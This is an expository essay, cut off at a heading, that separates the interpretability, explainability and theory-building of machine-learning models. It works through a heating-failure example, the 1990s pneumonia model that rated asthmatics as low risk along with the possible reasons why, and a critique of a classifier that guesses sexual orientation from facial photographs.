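# What a model learned, why it learned it, and what it teaches about the world: interpretability, explainability and theory-building in machine learning

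## The three questions and the words used for them

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to recorded examples so that the function can predict new cases. Doctors, economists, physicists and psychologists use such functions, and many also want to know how the function produces its output, what gave it its shape, and whether they can learn anything from it about disease, markets, planets or people. These three aims are called interpretability, explainability and theory-building. Researchers disagree about what the first two words mean, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one of the questions for an answer to another.

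### One model, three questions

Suppose a city wants to know which of its apartment buildings will lose their heating next winter. For each of 10,000 buildings, it has records of the boiler's age, the fuel, the average rent, whether a caretaker lives on site, and whether the city registered a heating failure last winter. An analyst fits a model to these records that predicts well. Oddly, the model gives a building a higher chance of failure if a caretaker lives there.

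What does the model do with the caretaker entry, and how good are its predictions? Why did it learn to predict more heating failures in buildings with caretakers? Has the city learned anything new about heating? The analyst can answer the first question from her desk, but the second is harder. Perhaps caretakers live mostly in large buildings, whose boilers fail more often. Perhaps caretakers report failures to the city, while tenants elsewhere often wait without calling, so the city never hears of many failures. Or perhaps caretakers tinker with boilers and break them. The model could make the same predictions in all three cases, but the city would have to draw a different conclusion in each.

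*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a *model* as any fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). The parameters θ are numbers, and training is the procedure that sets them from past measurements. In the heating example, x is the list of entries for one building, and each entry is a *feature*. A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature by its own parameter and adds the results. A neural network passes the features through several layers of such sums, with a further simple operation after each layer, and a single parameter need not have a meaning that a person could name. The *phenomenon* is the process in the world that the model is supposed to predict, here boiler failure, whether or not anyone records it.

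A model can reproduce its own training records and still do badly on new ones. The analyst therefore trains on 8,000 buildings and keeps back the other 2,000 as *held-out data*, to test how well the model predicts cases it was not trained on. The statistician Leo Breiman did the same in the 1970s when he tried to predict smog in Los Angeles. He recalls in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that he had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, and that he fitted equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The project failed because the final equation raised too many false alarms.

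A model can score well on held-out data by relying on a peculiarity that the
held-out data shares with the training data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes an imagined collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to label every orange thing a basketball and still score well on held-out photographs from that collection. The 2,000 spare buildings likewise share any peculiarities of the city's complaints line.

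An *attribution* is a number for how much one feature contributed to an output. Suppose a model's average prediction over all buildings is 17.5 per cent. For one building, the old boiler adds 4 points, the caretaker adds 6 and the type of fuel subtracts 3, giving a prediction of 24.5 per cent. SHAP, a widely used method, displays attributions this way, with a baseline, a contribution for each feature and a final prediction. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares these displays to a graph of the coefficients (the fitted parameters) of a linear model. The caretaker's 6 points are part of how the model calculated its prediction, so the city can't learn from them what would happen to the boiler if the caretaker moved out.

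One reason is that there may be a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a feature and the outcome. Building size could be one. Suppose that half of the 10,000 buildings are large and half small, and that 30 per cent of the large ones and 5 per cent of the small ones lose their heating, whether or not they have a caretaker. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the large buildings and 10 per cent of the small ones have a caretaker. Of the 4,500 buildings with caretakers, 1,225 lose their heating, or about 27 per cent. Of the 5,500 without, 525 do, which is under 10 per cent. The caretakers do no harm, yet a model with no information about size will rate buildings with caretakers as nearly three times as risky as those without. Lipton gives a medical example, in which the coefficient linking vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include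 signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

The *data-generating process* is the whole chain of causes that produced the data, including but not limited to confounders. For example, a boiler stops, somebody notices and telephones, and an inspector comes and fills in a form. Any of these steps can affect the model. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, illustrate this with models that predict which former prisoners will return to prison. A return requires an arrest and a conviction as well as a crime, so the features have to capture how police and courts behave as well as what the person does. They warn that a model without such features can be poorly specified and still perform well.

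### Radford and Joseph's definitions

Jason Radford, a political scientist, and Kenneth Joseph, a computer scientist, wrote their paper to show that technical remedies for the problems of machine learning on social data run out at some point, and that researchers then need social theory. In the course of this they take up the familiar complaint that models are "black boxes", and they separate three questions which, in their words, are "often treated interchangeably":

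- *Interpretability*: what did the model learn, and how well did it learn it? This covers the way the model turns a given input into an output, and how closely the output matches what the researcher expects.
- *Explainability*: why did the model learn this? Here the researcher looks for whatever it is about the (social) world that led the model to these relationships between inputs and outputs.
- *Theory-building*: what did we learn about the world from this model? The answer, if there is one, is new knowledge about the social world.

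Unusually, this scheme treats predictive accuracy as part of interpretability. Gambhir and her colleagues, by contrast, set aside how good a model is before discussing whether anybody can understand it. The definition of explainability is also less obvious than it seems, because it requires researchers to look beyond the model to the process that produced the data.

Radford and Joseph trace the confusion to the tools, since researchers often use one technique to answer several questions. Regularisation adds a penalty during training that pushes parameters towards zero. Attention, a mechanism in neural networks, gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Both leave researchers with fewer things to inspect, which helps with interpretability. Researchers then use what remains to explain how the parameters relate to the data-generating process, but that step needs separate support.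 In the preprint of their paper, Radford and Joseph point out that when features correlate, such techniques often keep some and drop others arbitrarily. Even if the heating file contained a figure for size, a regularised model might discard it and keep the caretaker feature.

Researchers also alter inputs one at a time to see how the output changes, or construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the model. Radford and Joseph count these as ways to explore both a model's performance, which is interpretability, and the limits of its understanding of the world, which they call theory-building. The second label seems too broad. If a model mistakes a doctored photograph of a turtle for something else, we learn about the model, and we need some further argument to learn anything about the world. Error analysis, the study of cases that a model got wrong, is a clearer example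 of overlap in the preprint. A list of errors shows the limits of what the model learned and can also suggest why it goes wrong.

Radford and Joseph give examples of researchers mixing up the questions but don't count how often it happens. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) make much the same criticism from the philosophy of science in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish auditing a model from drawing inferences about a phenomenon, and find that research on interpretation methods conflates the two. In their account, scientists who use these methods to study crop yields, personality traits or rainfall know that they are describing a model, but still often imply that the effects hold in the world.

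Radford and Joseph wrote in the preprint that the three questions "require distinct practices". In the published version they mention only different uses for social theory. In both versions they warn that a researcher who builds an explanation on the model's behaviour alone risks a *folk theory*, an account that people accept because it sounds sensible.

### Two older distinctions

Statisticians had this worry before the current terms existed. Breiman distinguished two goals of data analysis, predicting future responses and learning how nature connects the inputs to the responses. He also described two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of the data modelling culture, by his estimate 98 per cent of statisticians, assume a form for nature's mechanism, such as a linear equation with random noise, and draw their conclusions from the fitted parameters. Those in the algorithmic culture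 treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a function by how well it predicts.

Breiman's objection to the majority was that such conclusions are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". One of his examples is a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, and the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. People took this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had settled whether the data could answer the question. Breiman also noted that different models can fit the same data and pass the same checks, yet lead to different conclusions about nature. He still thought people could learn from models, and that accurate algorithmic models could give more reliable information about the relation between inputs and outputs than simple equations do.

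Galit Shmueli drew her line between explaining and predicting. By explanatory modelling Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, means the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses; predictive modelling aims at new observations. The two pull apart even in the arithmetic. For a new case with features x, the expected squared error of a prediction is

EPE = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

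Var(Y) is the error that would remain if the model were right and its parameters exact. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and the last term, estimation variance, comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants a small total error and will accept a little bias if it reduces estimation variance by more. A wrong model can therefore predict better than the correct one, so good predictions alone do not establish that the model has the same form as the process that generated the data.

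Shmueli thought prediction was useful to science. It can reveal patterns that nobody had hypothesised, allow rival theories to be compared, and show how predictable something is, so that a theorist knows how much is left to explain. She thought scientists neglected it. She and a colleague searched 1,072 articles from the two leading journals of information systems research and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which had modelled or tested prediction properly.

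### The same words with other meanings

Shmueli uses "explaining" to refer to causes in the world. Most writing on machine learning today uses the word to refer to the model, but there is little agreement beyond that. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability and explainability relate. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but not all interpretable models are explainable, and some use the two terms as synonyms.

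Lipton doubted that interpretability is a single idea. He divided it into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can extract from a trained model. Transparency has three forms. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for example whether one can prove that it arrives at a single solution. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, so Lipton rejected the common view that linear models are inherently interpretable and neural networks are not. Post hoc explanations include pictures, verbal justifications and similar past cases. They may be useful without revealing how the model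 works, much as people can explain their decisions although nobody can see how their brains made them.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes the two words more sharply. She calls a model interpretable if its designer has constrained its form, for instance to a few rules, so that people can use it or so that it is consistent with what they know about the subject. An explanation is a second model, built afterwards to imitate a black box. Her case against such explanations rests on *faithfulness*, the degree to which a description of a model matches what the model computes. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the original, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, though this argument does not establish how large the error is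 in a given case.

Her example of a serious error is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that imitates a program can closely match its outputs while using different features.

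Rudin states that "explanation" here means how a model works, not how the world works, so both of her terms belong under Radford and Joseph's interpretability. A two-line rule that adds 6 points for a caretaker would be fully interpretable, but the city still would not know why caretakers and failures go together. A readable model can help people find out. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced.

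Her usage, or a looser version of it, is still common. A typical example is *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper about rating the credibility of websites, which uses "interpretability" to mean understanding the model's internal mechanics and "explainability" to mean giving a reason after the fact.

The American standards agency NIST uses the terms almost the other way round. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI, which is now being revised, says that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Broniatowski, in a report for the same agency, illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is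 that the car's program detected irregularities in the flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. In the heating example, the caretaker's 6 points would be part of an explanation, and "inspect this building before the frost" would be an interpretation. Neither would show the city why caretakers are associated with failures.

In physics, Gambhir and her colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content. They interpret a model by understanding, at least roughly, how it gets from inputs and parameters to outputs, and explain it by connecting what they have found with existing knowledge of the subject. Under their definition, Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. The wrong constant would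 matter for Radford and Joseph, who include the accuracy of the output.

Gambhir and her colleagues also hold that interpretation must generally come before explanation, because one must first find something in the model to explain. Interpretation without explanation is fairly common, since a researcher may inspect the patterns that a layer of a network responds to and fail to relate them to any physics. The order is less strict on Radford and Joseph's definitions. If the city knows that caretakers report failures and tenants seldom do, it can expect almost any accurate model of its records to count caretakers as a bad sign, and can explain why, before anyone looks inside one. The analyst would still have to check that this particular model does so.

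| Source | "Interpretability" | "Explainability" | Place in Radford and Joseph's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency of the model or its training, and post hoc explanations | No separate concept; post hoc explanation is a branch of interpretability | Mostly interpretability |
| Rudin | A form that the designer has constrained so that people can use or understand it | A second model that imitates a black box | Interpretability in both cases |
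| NIST | Why the system made a decision, and its meaning for the user | How the system made the decision | NIST's explainability is close to interpretability; its interpretability has no exact counterpart |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Structure and inner workings, including the training procedure | Connection of the interpreted model to existing scientific knowledge | Structure belongs to interpretability; scientific content overlaps with explainability and theory-building |

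### Where the boundaries blur

Radford and Joseph's scheme has the advantage of giving knowledge about the world its own name. One of its two weak points is the boundary between explainability and theory-building. Suppose the analyst discovers that the city never hears of most failures in buildings without a caretaker. That explains why the model learned what it did. If nobody at the city had known it, it is also new knowledge about the social world, and so by definition theory-building. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, describe going from one to the other as a single step, in which a scientist combines an interpretation with knowledge of the field to explain a result, and so obtains a scientific outcome.

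Scope may separate an explanation of a model from a theory about the world better than novelty does, since novelty depends on what people already knew. An account of one city's complaints line explains one model, but the claim that official records undercount failures wherever no one has the job of reporting them applies much more widely and would need evidence from other cities. Radford and Joseph lean towards this view when they ask researchers to integrate many models and explanations into one coherent account of the world.

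The other weak point is the word "why". Radford and Joseph look for the answer in the world, but a model's form also depends on how it was trained. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks establish which computations a model performs but neglect why those computations developed. They would look for the reason in the training data, the objective, the architecture and the course of training. They also cite evidence that even high-level findings can change with the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a model's starting values, among other things. Two heating models trained with different seeds might divide the risk differently between the caretaker and the age of the boiler, even though the boilers, caretakers and records are the same for both. It would be a mistake to look for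 the cause of that difference in the city. A researcher can guard against this mistake by retraining the model with a new seed, and separately with new data, and checking which change makes the pattern disappear.

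## Asthma and pneumonia: a model that rated asthmatics as low risk

In the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh encountered a real-life version of the caretaker puzzle while training models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma narrows the airways, so nobody expected it to protect against a lung infection.

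### The rule and the neural network

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to save money by treating more pneumonia patients at home, and needed a model to identify those for whom this was safe. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients died.

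One of the methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. The asthma rule became known through a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, and he and his co-authors recall that the program learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

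The project also had a neural network, which was more accurate than the rules. Nobody could read the asthma pattern off its parameters, but the researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but were more worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received more vigorous treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and its predictions might lead doctors to send pregnant women home. The team instead used logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the parameter responsible and change it.

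Caruana and his colleagues use the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how much predictive performance this choice gave up. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

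The sacrifice was probably smaller than this gap suggests. The figures match those of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, who used a different database of 2,287 patients. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 when trained on only 800, and they suspected that their way of selecting variables was the cause. They were also predicting "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. On the 14,199 inpatients, Caruana and his colleagues put the network's lead at about 0.02.

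### An additive model finds the same pattern

Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a *generalised additive model*. Such a model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability p̂ that the patient dies. The function g converts it to log odds, ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each feature x_j has its own function f_j, which is learned in training and can take almost any shape. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f_j is a straight line. The researchers then added ten terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Anyone can inspect a single-feature term as a graph and a pair term as a heat map.

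The resulting model was as accurate as any other they tried. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the additive model without pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

To read a term, a reader looks up the patient's value on the graph and adds the result to the running total. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 10 per cent, close to the average in these records. For an 86-year-old, the age term adds about 0.35. If all the other terms are zero, this raises the total from −2.2 to −1.85 and the probability to about 13.6 per cent. For patients under 50, the age term subtracts about 0.25.

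The asthma term is negative. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds. A patient's log-odds would then fall from −2.2 to −2.5, and the predicted risk would fall from 10 to about 7.6 per cent. A doctor who distrusts the term can delete it, which returns the patient to 10 per cent, or change it to +0.3, which gives 13 per cent. Training makes each term average zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. Retraining without the asthma feature is different, because features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of its contribution.

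The model also has a term that counts the patient's diseases besides pneumonia, and asthma is one of the ten diseases on the list that Cooper and his colleagues published in 1997. A patient whose only other disease is asthma therefore scores one instead of zero on this term, and the model assigns a higher risk to one disease than to none. The model's full response to asthma is the sum of the asthma term, the count term and any pairwise terms that involve either, so deleting the asthma term leaves the count term unchanged.

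With that caution, Radford and Joseph's first question has a clear answer. The model subtracts risk for asthma, and it ranks held-out inpatients well.

### How a correct prediction can give bad advice

Caruana and his colleagues also explain why the model learned this. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, they write, and the care was so effective that their death rate was lower than average.

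An invented example shows how this could happen. A group of hospitals treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. All the asthmatics go to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward. The last row of the table gives the number of deaths that would occur if the patients stayed at home, numbers that no hospital record could contain.

| Invented figures | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
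|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths under existing care | 60 (6%) | 990 (11%) |
| Deaths if all stayed at home | 200 (20%) | 1,350 (15%) |

A model trained on the hospitals' records will predict a risk of 6 per cent for asthmatics and 11 per cent for the others. Its predictions will also hold for new patients, as long as the hospitals keep treating them the same way. Suppose the hospitals then send home the 1,000 patients with the lowest predicted risk. These are the asthmatics, and 200 of them die instead of 60. If the hospitals had sent home 1,000 of the other patients at random, the expected number of additional deaths would have been 40 instead of 140.

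Held-out data cannot reveal the mistake, because the asthmatics in it also received intensive care. Correcting the model to predict 20 per cent for asthmatics would worsen its test score. The model estimates the risk of death under the care patients received, but the hospitals need to know how that risk would change if they withdrew the care.

This problem is called *confounding by treatment*. Asthma affects both the treatment doctors choose and the chance of death, so the death rate among asthmatics mixes the danger of their disease with the benefit of their care. In this example, asthma lowers the number of deaths because it gets patients into intensive care, whereas the caretakers in the earlier calculation had no effect on the heating.

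The Pittsburgh researchers knew that their data had this weakness. Ambrosino and his colleagues warned in 1995 that using a model trained only on inpatients means assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. Cooper and his colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and added that the ideal remedy, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. The later database included outpatients, but the assumption remained. In the 2005 paper, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Doctors had treated 132 of those 394 in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

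### Was intensive care the reason?

Caruana and his colleagues present the intensive-care explanation as a fact and give no figures for it. They could not have calculated any from the study data, because the 46 features cover the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, but not treatment or stays in intensive care. The explanation probably comes from the project's doctors, who would have known how hospitals handled asthmatics at the time. Their knowledge is good evidence about where asthmatics were treated, but weaker evidence that intensive care saved enough of them to bring their death rate below that of other patients, which the explanation also requires.

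Another oddity in the same model has a better-supported explanation, because a published paper documents how the data were recorded. The graph for heart rate looked strange, and the researchers found that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that nobody had one between 40 and 120. They inferred that the database stored normal values as zero. The 1997 paper confirms that the company that compiled the records entered a zero for normal findings, and adds that it did the same for findings the medical record did not mention.

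The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and his colleagues only "suspect" that earlier and more aggressive care explains this, and they call for further investigation. Their published evidence about asthma is no stronger, so the same caution seems right there.

More recent hospital data complicate the story because they also link asthma to a lower risk of death. In *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, a letter in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) studied people in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin or soft-tissue infection. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Their main 2012 sample had 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without. According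 to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017), the odds ratio for death in hospital, comparing patients with asthma to those without, was 0.41 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.45) after adjustment for sex, age, income, race and other illnesses. If 10 per cent of comparable patients without asthma died, an odds ratio of 0.41 would mean that about 4.4 per cent of those with asthma did.

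The asthmatics were also less likely to enter intensive care. *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, Zein and Erzurum's summary of their own work, gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.64 to 0.99). More frequent intensive care therefore cannot explain the lower mortality in that sample. It could still explain the pattern of 1987 and 1988, because hospitals may have changed their practice in the 24 years between, and the later sample covered three kinds of infection and excluded current and former smokers. Asthmatics might also have gone to intensive care less often because fewer of them were very ill, even if doctors admitted them more readily than equally ill patients without asthma.

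Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied 2,469 patients with severe sepsis who were already in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Of those without asthma, 34.4 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 21.6 per cent of the 125 whose asthma was stable. After adjustment for the severity of illness and many other conditions, the risk was still about a third lower for patients with stable asthma. Because all the patients were in intensive care, admission alone cannot explain the difference, but the researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor with a roughly twofold association with death could. Another 17 patients were in the middle of an asthma attack, and seven of them died in intensive care, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. A yes-or-no feature for asthma, like the one in the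 pneumonia data, does not distinguish patients with stable asthma from those having an attack.

### Other possible explanations

Doctors may admit an asthmatic with mild pneumonia and send home a person without asthma who is equally ill. The asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill on average, and a larger share of them would survive even if everyone received the same care. Ekbom, Quint and colleagues (2019), in *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids*, followed more than 7,000 Swedish adults for about a decade and found that those with asthma were over three times as likely to enter hospital with pneumonia. The figure doesn't show whether they caught serious pneumonia more often or doctors admitted them more readily. Either way, a low death rate in hospital need not mean a low risk overall. If a group is admitted three times as often as others and its patients are half as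 likely to die there, it still has one and a half times as many hospital deaths per head.

Some direct evidence points to milder illness. *Differences in mortality among patients with asthma and COPD* found that hospital patients with asthma had lower organ failure scores and lower mortality than patients with no airway disease. The odds ratio for death was 0.65 after adjustment for age, diabetes and other factors. Patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease common among smokers, had higher scores and higher mortality. Asthmatics may also seek help sooner, because they are used to watching their breathing. The pneumonia records would obscure some of this, because they contain each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and prompt treatment could have kept some readings from getting worse during that time.

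Many asthmatics take steroids, which reduce inflammation. *Preadmission oral corticosteroids are associated with reduced risk of acute respiratory distress* (2017) reports that, among 1,080 critically ill patients with sepsis, those who had taken oral steroids before admission were less likely to develop acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53, but the unadjusted difference, 35 against 42 per cent, could easily have been due to chance. Inhaled steroids may do harm. Ekbom and his colleagues found more hospital stays for pneumonia among asthmatics who used one of these, fluticasone, year after year, but only 19 asthmatics in that analysis went to hospital.

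The asthma label may be misleading. The pneumonia database recorded a missing history as "no asthma", just as it recorded a missing heart rate as normal. If staff wrote down less about patients who arrived confused or close to death, some dying asthmatics would have been counted as patients without asthma. Doctors can also confuse asthma with COPD, which matters if the two diseases have opposite associations with death.

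Finally, asthma might protect people. Zein and Erzurum suggest that an already overactive immune system kills bacteria faster. *Allergic lung inflammation alters neither susceptibility to Streptococcus pneumoniae infection nor inducibility* reports that a short bout of allergic lung inflammation neither protected mice against one common cause of pneumonia nor made the infection deadlier. This counts against the idea for that bacterium, but human asthma lasts for years and has several forms. Zein told Healio that earlier studies had linked asthma to a higher risk of some invasive infections, and thought differences in sample size, exclusion criteria and method might explain the conflict.

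Several of these explanations could be true together. Separating them would take information that the 46 features lack.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Time of and reason for each admission to intensive care; severity on arrival | The advantage is largest in hospitals that send asthmatics to intensive care most readily |
| Earlier arrival | Days since the first symptom; hours until the first antibiotic | The advantage disappears among patients treated equally early |
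| Milder cases | Severity before treatment, for outpatients as well as inpatients | The advantage disappears once outpatients are included and severity is equal |
| Steroids | Prescriptions before admission and doses in hospital | People who take the same steroids for other diseases have the same advantage |
| Recording of asthma | Lung-function tests; a second reading of charts by people who do not know who died | The advantage shrinks when the diagnoses are corrected |
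| Biology | All of the above, and the type of asthma | An advantage remains and varies with the type of immune response |

### What follows for asthma and for the model

In the 1987 and 1988 records, asthma was associated with a lower risk of death among adults in hospital with pneumonia, given the other features in the model. Later studies of other patients found similar associations, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to one database. These findings don't show that asthma protects people from pneumonia, or that an asthmatic with pneumonia can safely stay at home.

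The records do not establish that asthma raises the risk either. Caruana and his colleagues write that asthmatics "in fact" have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. That may well be true, and a doctor has good reason to act on it, but the claim must come from medical knowledge, because the records cover only hospitalised patients. The same paper warns readers not to interpret the model's graphs causally.

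The researchers could repair the model without settling the second question. Deleting the asthma term stops the model from treating asthma as a reason to send someone home, whatever caused the pattern. If intensive care caused it, the deletion prevents deaths, whereas if asthma is truly protective, some patients will occupy hospital beds they don't need. Doctors can prefer unnecessary admissions to preventable deaths without knowing which explanation is correct.

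Deleting the asthma term does not make the prediction right, however. In the invented example, it would raise the predicted risk for asthmatics from 6 per cent to roughly 11 per cent, the same as for everyone else, but their risk at home is 20 per cent. A doctor who wants to correct the term needs to know how much of the asthmatics' survival was due to their care.

A randomised trial can test whether such a model is safe to use, even while its patterns remain unexplained. In 1997 Cooper and his colleagues proposed a trial that would randomise doctors instead of patients, so that only some doctors saw the model's predictions. All would remain free to overrule the predictions, and the researchers would compare how many patients went home and how they fared. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could consult a mortality model used fewer hospital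 resources, without harm to patients' well-being. Such a trial can show that doctors make good decisions with a model's help, but not why the asthmatics of 1987 and 1988 survived.

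## Sexual orientation and personality from photographs of faces

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, which describes a classifier that tells photographs of gay people from photographs of straight people. They argued that it relied largely on the shape of the face, and that the differences in shape fitted a theory about hormones before birth. This agreement with a theory they knew made the pattern tempting to accept, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers distrusted the asthma pattern because it contradicted what doctors knew.

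### The classifier and its score

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. The pictures showed nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women, all white and aged 18 to 35. Half of these people were looking for a partner of their own sex, and the researchers labelled them gay and the others straight.

They used VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had already trained on a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities to recognise the same person in different pictures. Leuner (2019) rebuilt the classifier and describes the steps in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria. Without its last layer, the network converts a cropped face into 4,096 numbers. A standard technique compresses these to 500. A logistic regression, the only step that uses the sexual orientation labels, then turns the 500 numbers into a probability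 that the person is gay, and is fitted separately for men and women.

The model's AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. People recruited online to judge the same photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on spotting bad quantitative arguments, objects that their comparison of a classifier with human judges was unfair, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges had no practice. A trained program could beat novices at blackjack by betting better on the cards that everyone can see, without seeing any hidden cards. Likewise, the judges may have noticed every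 beard and pair of glasses without knowing how much weight to give each. A fairer test would let them study labelled photographs first.

### From pairs to a population

An AUC describes pairs that contain one gay and one straight person. In the population, straight people greatly outnumber gay people, and mistakes about them pile up. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the formula for the chance that a person whom a classifier labels gay really is gay:

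Pr(gay | labelled gay) = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

Here p is the proportion of gay people in the population, α the proportion of gay people whom the classifier labels correctly, and β the same proportion for straight people. If p = 0.04 and α = β = 0.9, then 400 of every 10,000 people are gay, and the classifier labels 360 of them correctly. It also labels 960 of the 9,600 straight people as gay. Only 360 of the 1,320 people labelled gay are gay, or 27 per cent. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to label about 96 per cent of straight people correctly before half of its "gay" labels were correct.

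Kosinski and Wang answer this and other objections in an online note with the same title as their paper, last updated in 2022. They imagine a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 ranking 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by their probability of being gay. They concede that labelling every man straight would be 93 per cent accurate. But 47 of the 100 highest-ranked men are gay, compared with about seven in a random 100. So are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten.

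Both calculations are correct. Gelman and his colleagues consider a classifier that labels everybody, while Kosinski and Wang consider one that labels only the people with the highest scores. A hostile government could do a lot of harm with that short list, even though the classifier is a poor guide to most people, who are not near the top of the ranking. The example also assumes five photographs of each man. With only one, the AUC is lower and the short list would contain more mistakes.

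### What each claim needs

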